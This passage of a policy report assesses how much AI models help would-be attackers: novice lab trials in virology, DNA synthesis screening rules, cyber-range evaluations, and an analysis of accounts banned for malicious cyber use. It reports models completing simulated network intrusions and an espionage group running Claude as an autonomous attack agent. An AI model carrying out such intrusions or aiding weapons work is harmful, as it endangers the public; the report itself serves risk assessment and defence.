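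AI did not help on one long virology task. The control group averaged 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI made no difference because they had given everyone the key paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, much of AI's advantage in on-screen tasks comes from finding and selecting information. This result is less reliable than the others, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

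### Why the gains shrink at the bench

Differences in their tasks help explain why one of the two larger studies found a large benefit from AI and the other a small one. Newer AI can't explain it, because both studies used models from about the same time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Unlike someone answering a written question, a person at the bench who has the correct answer still has to put it into practice, notice if something has gone wrong and work out why. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills are easier to learn by watching somebody than by reading a description.

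Confident mistakes also do more harm in a laboratory than on a test. They can waste several days of work, and a novice may not know whether the advice or their own handling was at fault. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI who said they were completely certain of an answer scored only about 45% on average.

Novices also have trouble asking the right question. Experts usually write the questions in biology tests, using technical terms and including the details that matter. A novice may not know which details to mention. In the Active Site trial, AI helped most with growing cells, for which people got useful step-by-step instructions. The AI group did worse on only one task, assembling DNA, where the models often made errors and people struggled to get correct advice.

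Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it helped.

The on-screen tests are relevant to attacks because some of an attacker's work is reading, planning and solving problems on a computer. But a fourfold improvement on those tests doesn't imply that someone is four times as likely to carry out an attack.

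### Developers' own trials

The Active Site trial tested AI from mid-2025, which developers have replaced several times since. METR points out in its commentary that companies launched four leading models while the trial ran, and that a team of four had spent more than a year on it. Developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they mostly test written plans.

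The largest of these tests comes from Amazon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how 527 participants without specialist expertise wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with.

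Unusually, the graders in Amazon's study also estimated how likely security forces were to stop the plot at each stage. AI made no material difference to the biological plans on any measure. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale, both when people planned with AI from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. A smaller benefit could therefore have gone uncounted. The plots were also imaginary, so the graders' estimates of interception are informed guesses. According to Gupta and colleagues, an earlier RAND test of models from the summer of 2023 also found no significant effect on biological attack plans.

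In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its safety tests, Anthropic reported a trial with more highly trained people. Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult virology task. Anthropic counted how many of 18 critical failures each plan contained. Any one of them would have made the whole procedure fail.

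Plans by the 12 people who used Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average and were significantly better than those by the six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best plan still had two critical failures. Plans by ten people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 critical failures. Those by an earlier group using the even older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so people with a newer model didn't always write better plans. The groups were small and worked under slightly different conditions, which may explain the difference.

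Anthropic adds that there would be a significant gap between writing even a perfect plan and carrying it out. The trial is therefore better evidence of progress since 2025 in writing plans than in carrying them out in the lab.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more recent trial, in which the AI developer Reflection gave novices either its new model, Beam, or a rival model, Kimi K3, for a planning exercise. This comparison can help Reflection judge whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available. It can't show how much AI helps novices who already have the internet, because both groups had AI. The trial was small and its result was not statistically significant. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

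### Time saved or only success

Most of these trials measured whether people succeeded, or how good their work was, and not how much sooner they finished.

| Study | Participants | Setting | Evidence about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory | Time to success on each task |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Laboratory | Number of attempts only |
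| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer | Scores at intervals |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Written plans | None |
| Anthropic | 28 biologists in the 2026 groups | Written plans | Fixed limit of 16 hours |

Hong and colleagues provide the only direct measurement, and they found that AI users were faster at one task, growing cells. AI users succeeded on average 33 days into the trial, about six days sooner than the internet group, which averaged 39. By another measure, half the AI group had succeeded by day 31 and half the internet group by day 45.

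The six-day figure reflects more than faster work, because the average counts everyone who never succeeded as having taken the full 53 days. It therefore falls when more people succeed, even if nobody speeds up. A rough calculation from the published success rates suggests that this effect accounts for a little over half of the six days. People were also working on several tasks at once, so Hong and colleagues treat these times as a sign of general efficiency, not as a measure of speed on a particular task.

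The average time for the three core tasks together was about 52 days in both groups. These averages are almost useless for comparing speed, because about 94% of the participants never finished and were counted as taking the maximum time. Even if all four successful AI users had finished on the first day, their group's average would have fallen by less than two days.

In the DNA task, AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than participants without AI, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. In a real plot, ordering sooner would shorten the planning step, but a plotter who ordered the wrong materials would have to order again, which would give a supplier a second chance to notice.

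How much saving six days would matter depends on who could have noticed the attacker in that time. If the hypothetical plotter acquired the means in 14 days instead of 20, the chance of interception would fall from 60% to 55%. If the six days were instead cut from work in a private room, where nobody else could see it, the chance would hardly change.

The study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that AI sometimes does more than save time. The researchers asked participants for their best answer at regular intervals. On most of the problem sets, the AI group's scores rose over time, while the control group's stayed largely flat. If AI only saved time, the control group should have been slowly catching up. But an attacker may have months, and a few hours of flat scores don't show what someone could learn from the internet over that longer period.

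The strongest claim about time comes from more than a dozen experts whom Anthropic asked to explore what Mythos Preview could do for an attacker. They consistently said it could compress weeks of reading across several fields into a single session. Nobody timed them, and they may have overestimated how long the work would have taken without help. Still, they know how long such reading normally takes them, and the claim fits other evidence that AI is most useful for finding and combining information.

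The reading is also the part of a plot that others are least likely to notice. Saving time on it would therefore lower the chance of interception only slightly, as in the invented example, unless defenders could see the reading happening.

### Novices or trained people

One objection to this research is that it tests the wrong people. A novice with AI still has to acquire years of practical skill, whereas a trained biologist already has it and may lack only some knowledge from a neighbouring field. On this view, a little help could enable a trained biologist to carry out an attack, while much more help would still leave a novice far from able to.

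Some evidence suggests that AI helps experts more than novices. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, AI improved the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for 50 biologists with PhDs and by 0.25 points for 50 students, though neither improvement was statistically significant. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, experts consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios, while no biologist without a weapons background did so without critical shortcomings. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities that people already have.

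Several of Anthropic's experts also thought the model helped most where the user knew least. They were specialists asking about fields next to their own, so their impression may not apply to novices. One of them warned that the impression might arise because people miss errors in subjects they don't know well.

But there are far more novices than trained biologists. Suppose a country has 10,000 people with the relevant training and 10 million without it, and the same small share of each group would attempt an attack. Raising a trained person's chance of success by ten percentage points would then add as many successful attacks as raising a novice's by a hundredth of a percentage point. A trial of 153 people could not detect such a small change.

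The number of novices who try matters only if a novice has some real chance of success, and a single missing skill could make success practically impossible. The 5% who finished the core tasks with AI don't settle whether novices have that chance, because they had a laboratory and materials that most novices would have to obtain. Trained people can also fail, as Aum Shinrikyo's scientists did in their biological attack.

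Novices and trained people also differ in how easily others could notice them. A novice has to learn the basics, find somewhere to work, buy equipment and probably fail several times. Someone who works in a laboratory may already have the equipment and an ordinary reason to use it. AI that helps novices could therefore lead to many attempts with a fairly long interception window, while AI that helps trained people could lead to a few attempts with a short one. Defenders might stop a larger share of the novices' attempts and still struggle to handle the number of them.

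Anthropic separates the risk that a model significantly helps people with basic technical training to produce known weapons from the risk that it helps expert teams to produce new and much worse ones. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that Anthropic already treats several of its models as posing the first risk. This does not contradict the Active Site result, since Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Mythos Preview even though it said it was hard to be confident whether the model was capable enough to pose that risk.

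Anthropic's judgements about experts have become less certain. In April 2026, the company decided that Mythos Preview did not pose the second risk. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described the judgement as much less clear. The company later concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the threshold. The outside reviewers agreed that this was likely, but noted that the conclusion might rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed chemical weapons.

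Anthropic expected Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, to give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. It was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise. A laboratory trial with experienced biologists could reduce that uncertainty, particularly if it recorded how long each step took, but none seems to have appeared by mid-2026. METR argues in a commentary that researchers should start piloting such trials now, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define when the work is new.

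## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A trained biologist has less to learn than a novice, but either may have to buy synthetic DNA, which companies make to order from a sequence the customer sends. The Active Site trial did not include buying DNA. AI can help people work out what to order, but a company still has to make and ship the DNA, and it can check the order first.

In 2006, a US federal advisory board recommended focusing on the point at which a digital sequence becomes physical DNA. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) describe this recommendation in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* and add that researchers still regard that point as the key one for intercepting misuse.

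### Checking the order and the customer

A company that screens its orders uses software to compare the requested sequence with databases of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.

People who develop vaccines and tests need some of the sequences that screening flags, so a match does not mean the customer is dangerous. Somebody at the company therefore has to look at a flagged order, and may ask the customer for a licence or contact the safety officer at the customer's institution. The company can then fill, delay or refuse the order, and it may alert the authorities.

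Companies began screening orders voluntarily. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government first issued guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Between those dates, leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its shared protocol covers both checks, as well as record keeping and alerts to the authorities (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*).

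Research published in 2025 found that AI design tools could weaken screening, and providers updated their systems in response.

### Why the check still works when learning is faster

An order exposes the buyer to detection at once, however long it took to prepare, so the daily rates in the interception formula don't apply to it.

Suppose each plotter in the invented example has to place one order, and the supplier has a 50% chance of recognising the danger and stopping the plot. The check then stops half of the plotters who would otherwise have succeeded.

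| Plot | Chance of interception without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 115 days | 60% | 80% |
| Learning takes 6 days | 56% | 78% |
| Learning takes 6 days and no helper | 40% | 70% |

In this example, AI lowers the chance of interception by 20 percentage points without the check and by 10 with it. The check increases the chance of catching the shortest plot more than it does for the longest, because other people have fewer opportunities to notice the shortest one.

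There is good reason to expect DNA screening to work better than watching for suspicious purchases of ordinary goods. Strom and colleagues studied 68 older terrorist plots that were foiled, and a purchase or a stockpile was never the first clue. A shop that sells ordinary goods usually can't tell what a customer will do with them, but a DNA company receives an exact description of the product before making it and can compare that description with a list of dangerous sequences. The published case for DNA screening rests more on such reasoning than on a record of foiled plots.

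A DNA supplier can also prevent harm without the police by refusing an order. This withholds physical material the buyer needs, whereas a ban from ChatGPT took away only Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. If the supplier also reports the order, the police may have time to investigate, because much of the laboratory work comes after ordering. Novices in the Active Site trial needed weeks for such work even with AI.

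### The rules at the end of 2026

Governments can recommend screening, make it a condition of public funding, or require every supplier to do it. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares these approaches. As of the end of 2026, Britain recommends screening, the United States has chosen the funding condition, and the European Union is considering a requirement for all suppliers.

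| | Voluntary | Binding | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Health department guidance of 2023 | Funding condition issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Bills covering all suppliers |
| European Union | Industry standards | No EU-wide duty to screen | European Biotech Act |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Controls on listed pathogens and toxins, but no general duty to screen | Legislation under consideration |

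In 2023 ASPR, the emergency preparedness office of the US health department, set baseline standards for the industry in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA). In 2024 the White House science office, OSTP, added a funding condition in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which it presented as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

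Under the new policy, people and organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must check its customers, keep records for at least eight years and report flagged orders, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. The supplier must also screen its orders through a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested.

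This testing is the largest change from the 2024 framework, which relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under the new policy, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, and requires them to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised.

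A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. That gives universities a strong reason to control where their staff buy DNA.

But the policy puts the duty on federally funded buyers, and few people planning an attack are likely to have a federal grant. It would affect them mainly if it led suppliers to screen every customer. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may well do so, since one system is simpler to run than two, but NTI points out that nothing requires it. The policy "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders" but provides no means of enforcing this. It also leaves a substantial share of legitimate research uncovered. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that 25% of American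 research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress would go further. A law would also be harder to undo than the November policy, which a later administration can revise. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to issue regulations within a year of enactment, according to Congress Docket. NTI wants Congress to merge it with the House bill and cover every supplier, whoever the buyer is. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

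The European Union's proposal is broader than the American policy. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act, arguing that "divergent or absent national rules" raise costs and weaken prevention. The act would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue. The act would also set rules for benchtop machines and impose duties to report suspicious transactions. An advisory group would watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027, and the final text could still change.

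Britain's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers suppliers and their customers, and mentions AI among the developments that may increase the risk. Compliance is voluntary. A 2001 law binds anyone handling listed pathogens and toxins, and it can apply to related synthetic DNA, according to a survey by RAND Europe and DSIT, the British science ministry. But it does not create a general duty for suppliers to screen orders.

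The UK government wrote in a policy paper that wider access to synthetic DNA "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk". By August 2026 ministers were considering legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter. One option would require suppliers to establish that their customers are legitimate and to inform the authorities. Although the article presents this as regulation of AI, the duty would apply whether or not the buyer had used AI.

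### How many suppliers screen

A supplier's refusal is much less useful if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere, so the value of screening depends first on how widely suppliers screen. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify.

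That is about one company in ten, but the share of orders screened could be higher. Some suppliers may screen without saying so publicly. The count also gives a tiny company the same weight as a very large one, and many of the largest screen voluntarily. A better measure would be the share of orders that go through both checks, but calculating it would require suppliers to disclose their sales.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity projects, set a goal of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. If there are still 700 suppliers then, more than 560 would have to screen, about eight times the number that outsiders can identify today. Monrad and colleagues also want 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, since a supplier can have a screening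 system that works badly.

In the invented example, if only half of orders go to suppliers that screen, the chance that the check stops the plot falls from 50% to 25%. This lowers the chance of intercepting the shortest plot from 70% to 55%. The real drop could be larger, because buyers can choose suppliers that don't screen.

American rules could improve screening abroad. Buyers in the United States account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies that want their business would have to comply. Mehta and Hopkins think American regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. But they wrote before the November policy, and their estimate assumes requirements for the whole American market. A rule that covers only federally funded buyers gives foreign suppliers less reason to comply.

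Voluntary screening also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. They pay for software and staff, and their customers may wait longer than those of a competitor that does not screen. This helps explain why large American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would bind them, since a uniform rule would make their competitors pay too. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that such a rule would also lower the cost of each check through economies of scale. Yet large companies can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than small ones, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that badly designed rules could protect large companies from competition. They recommend independent screening services, which would spare small suppliers from building their own systems.

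### Costs and false alarms

Zakaria and colleagues report that studies for Britain and the EU found screening can make economic sense, with inaction costing well more than screening. Their organisations include RAND, which produced the EU study, and SecureDNA, which provides screening, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

Zakaria and colleagues value the world market for DNA synthesis at $5.95 billion in 2026. Suppose that screening every order cost 1% of that, or about $60 million a year, and that an engineered pandemic would cost $1 trillion. Screening would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a pandemic by about one in 17,000 each year. Under these assumptions, even a very small reduction in risk would make screening worthwhile. The calculation doesn't show how much screening reduces the risk, and nobody can measure so small a change in the chance of such a rare event.

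False alarms are another drawback, and there are few public figures on them. Zakaria and colleagues say that they occur, partly because reference databases are incomplete, but give no rate. Even a low rate would matter, because hardly any customers mean harm. If suppliers received a million orders a year and flagged 1% of them, they would have 10,000 to review, almost all from honest researchers. If questioning the customers resolved 99% of those, suppliers would still have 100 to refer to the authorities.

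The 10,000 would be far more work for the police than the 100. Under the November policy, verified screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns that they can't resolve. If the screening services pass on every match, the FBI could face a backlog. NIST has yet to standardise the procedures, and the number of reports will depend heavily on how much checking it expects before one is sent.

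### Records and the route to the authorities

How well screening works also depends on whether suppliers report the orders they refuse. If a supplier refuses an order and tells nobody, the next supplier won't know about the attempt. When suppliers report refused orders, each further attempt gives the authorities another chance to notice the buyer. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of being reported, three attempts would have an 87.5% chance of producing at least one report.

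GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, published in June 2026, argues that suppliers should record orders so that investigators can trace a threat to its source. Its signatories also expect traceability to deter misuse. Both benefits are plausible, but suppliers can keep records without sharing them. To intercept an attack, somebody has to connect a suspicious order with other information while the plot is still under way.

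Companies may hesitate to tell competitors about their customers, and an honest researcher wrongly suspected by one supplier could come under suspicion at others. Mehta and Hopkins note that political mistrust between countries makes sharing harder. Reporting to a public authority avoids some of these problems, because the authority can compare reports without showing one company another's customer list.

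A DNA supplier has an easier decision than OpenAI had about Van Rootselaar, because it can report an order when the sequence matches a list and the customer can't explain it, without first deciding whether violence is imminent. But somebody still has to act on the report, and nobody did in time after Breivik's purchase in Poland.

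## Which stages of a cyberattack AI speeds up

Someone breaking into a computer network can do nearly every step from a keyboard and rarely depends on a supplier who might refuse an order. An AI model can therefore carry out the steps as well as explain them, which makes it easier than in biology to measure which parts of an attack AI changes.

### The stages that cost attackers most

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes judging an AI model by how much it would reduce the resources an attack requires. The researchers started from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence staff. These include the use of Google's Gemini by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. The records show what attackers wanted from AI but not how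 often it helped them.

Using these and other records of intrusions, the researchers picked seven types of attack chain that were common, did serious harm and seemed likely to benefit from AI. The seven were phishing, malware such as ransomware, attacks that flood a service with traffic, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks through software flaws that the maker doesn't know about.

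Ten of Google's security experts estimated what it would cost a moderately skilled colleague to repeat thirteen well-known attacks without AI, with a separate estimate for each stage of the cyber kill chain. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took up at least a tenth of an attack's total cost.

| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
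| Weaponization | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |

AI help matters more at stages that make up a larger share of an attack's cost. If AI made weaponization ten times cheaper, the whole attack would cost about 32% less, while the same improvement at the installation stage would save about 3%. Rodriguez and colleagues want to reprice the same attack chains as AI improves, much as economists measure inflation by repricing the same basket of goods.

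The estimates are rough. All ten experts worked for one company, and the thirteen attacks, which included Stuxnet (discovered in 2010), were unusually damaging. A criminal who rents ready-made tools may spend very little on weaponization. Excluding one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, lowers the share for actions on objectives (the last row) from 18% to 11%.

The effort a stage takes also doesn't tell us how much it exposes the attacker. Weaponization happens on the attacker's own computers, where the target can't see it. Making it easier lets more people attack, and lets the same people attack more often, but the target still has as much time as before to notice each intruder. Installation takes little effort, but by then the intruder is on the target's machines and may set off an alarm. Saving a few hours there could therefore matter more for interception than saving weeks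 on weaponization.

### The 2025 test

To see where AI might reduce the resources an attack requires, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges that an outside company had kept private, so the answers could not have been in its training data. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

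It did best at avoiding detection and attribution, where it succeeded 40% of the time, and at developing malware, where it succeeded 30% of the time. It succeeded only 11% of the time at gathering information and 6% at exploiting software flaws. It often made small mistakes in long sequences of commands or kept trying minor variations of a failed approach. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, rather than giving them breakthrough capabilities.

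These scores are out of date, because later models do far better. They also measure how often a model succeeds, not how much work it saves an attacker. A model that solves 30% of malware challenges doesn't necessarily reduce the work of making malware by 30%, since an attacker may still have to check its output and deal with the other 70%.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a longer test called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The designers planted a route for the attacker to find. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

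In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated attack, finishing in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished in six of ten. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, on an industrial site, that no model had finished before.

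*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, gives the latest result for The Last Ones. By its last update in August, the two best models had finished The Last Ones in six and seven of ten attempts.

| Model | Reported | Average steps reached | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | None |
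| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best American models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to compare two models reliably. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as three against six more than a third of the time. The count for GPT-5.5 also changed; Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave AISI's first figure as two of ten. The rise in the average number of steps, from 16 to 28.5 in a few months, is better evidence of progress.

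An attempt by an AI model costs much less than an expert's time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. At the $500,000 salary that Google's researchers assumed, 20 hours of an expert's time would cost about $5,000. The expert would be expected to finish, however, and none of the three models did. DeepSeek V4-Pro's run got less far than one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not among the best at this work even when it was released.

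The cost of a completed attack is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. A model that cost $85 a run and succeeded six times in ten would cost about $142 per completed attack, still a small fraction of the expert's pay.

The open-weight results matter for stopping attacks because AI companies cannot see how people use these models. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3's single complete run came about three months after Mythos Preview's first. If this continues, attackers will be able to use a new capability unobserved within a few months of its first appearance in a model that its developer can monitor.

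### Good at each stage, or able to finish

A high score on separate tasks doesn't guarantee a completed attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one. At 95% per step, it completes the attack about 19% of the time, and at 99%, about 72%. The gain of four percentage points would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it almost quadruples the number of completed attacks.

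On this simple model, finishing three times in ten requires about 96% reliability per step, and finishing seven times in ten requires about 99%. In practice, some steps are harder than others, and an AI model can retry a step. It usually fails because one step is too difficult or because it loses track of what it was doing. AISI notes that it can't determine from its results which of these is the cause.

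Comparisons between models suggest that finishing an attack is partly a separate ability from carrying out its individual steps. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's individual tasks, but on the simulated networks it matched only the older Opus 4.5. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes the same pattern, in which a model writes code or analyses a network well but fails when it has to put such tasks in order or recover from its own mistakes. Irregular argues that tests of single tasks therefore underestimate the risk. One would expect them to overestimate it, since a test that misses these failures makes a model look more capable than it is.

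AISI also tracks the length of the individual tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. A doubling means that AI can do harder work, not that an attack takes half as long.

### Simulated networks without defenders

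The network in The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, so the detection rate in the interception formula is zero at every step. A model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The test measures whether a model can get through the attack chain, and a clumsy model that would have alerted a real security team in the first hour gets the same score as a stealthy one.

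AISI has since built harder networks. The hardest, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, the fastest taking about five hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 runs before a technical fault unrelated to the test stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

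This test measures elapsed time, which bears directly on how long defenders would have to stop an attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. One update cut the median time by almost two-thirds. At the newer model's pace, an attack that started at 5 p.m. would finish before 8:30 the next morning.

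Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but still no security team or AI system responding to the intrusion. Zorz lists other differences from real conditions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, which might have shortened their times. To measure how much faster AI is than people, AISI would need to time human experts on the same network.

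Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a more encouraging result for defenders. The model scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra always solved Zero Energy and Sol never did. These are different tests, and a single score can miss a lot. But if the pattern holds, newer models will still set off alarms, and defenders will have less time to respond.

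Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but AISI reports that the model broke into a more secure network every time. The two organisations probably mean different things by a secure target, and the unintended head start in AISI's test may explain part of the difference.

A better test would include active defenders, as RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes simulated networks with AI defenders. In some of those tests, the defenders kept the attacker from reaching any of its goals. A test on an undefended network can't show whether defenders would stop the attack, and the same tools that speed up an attack may also speed up the response.

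### What real attackers ask for

Simulated attacks show what a model can do when researchers tell it to attack. Security analysts often describe real attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have been observed using, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. Each technique has a number, so analysts in different organisations can tell when they are describing the same one.

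*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched 13,873 actions to techniques in the catalogue. The actions came from 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Most attackers wanted help with preparation. Of the 832, 69% used Claude to develop tools, chiefly malware, which belongs to the stage Google's experts had found the most expensive. Even more, 84%, used it to hide from defences. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network. That tactic and three others from late in an attack made up less than 9% of all recorded actions.

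So AI probably saved most of these people time and money before the target could have seen anything. But Anthropic had a record of their use, and it banned them. The sample can't include attackers who Anthropic didn't notice or who used open-weight models, and Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could contribute and how much harm could result. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that Anthropic's better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more requests for help with work inside a network. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

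### Why counting techniques can miss an agent

In Anthropic's data, the number of techniques an attacker used was only weakly correlated with the attacker's risk score. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. The median attacker used 16 techniques. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used 30 and had the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

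Guru and colleagues attribute this to the way the group linked its techniques. The group had built software around Claude that let the model act as an agent, moving from one stage to the next and deciding what to try without waiting for a person. MITRE ATT&CK has a number for each technique the agent used, but it doesn't cover how the agent decided what to do next. Two attacks can therefore match the same catalogue entries even if a person spent weeks on one and an agent ran most of the other.

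Anthropic designed the risk score to award points for how much the model contributes, so a campaign run largely by an agent was bound to score highly. But the difference between helping with a single stage and linking stages together doesn't depend on the score, as another invented example shows.

Suppose an intruder inside a network has five stages of the attack left. Each stage takes four hours of work, and between stages the intruder spends 20 hours sleeping, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Defenders have a 1% chance of noticing the intruder each hour.

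| What changes | Hours inside the network | Chance of interception |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 63% |
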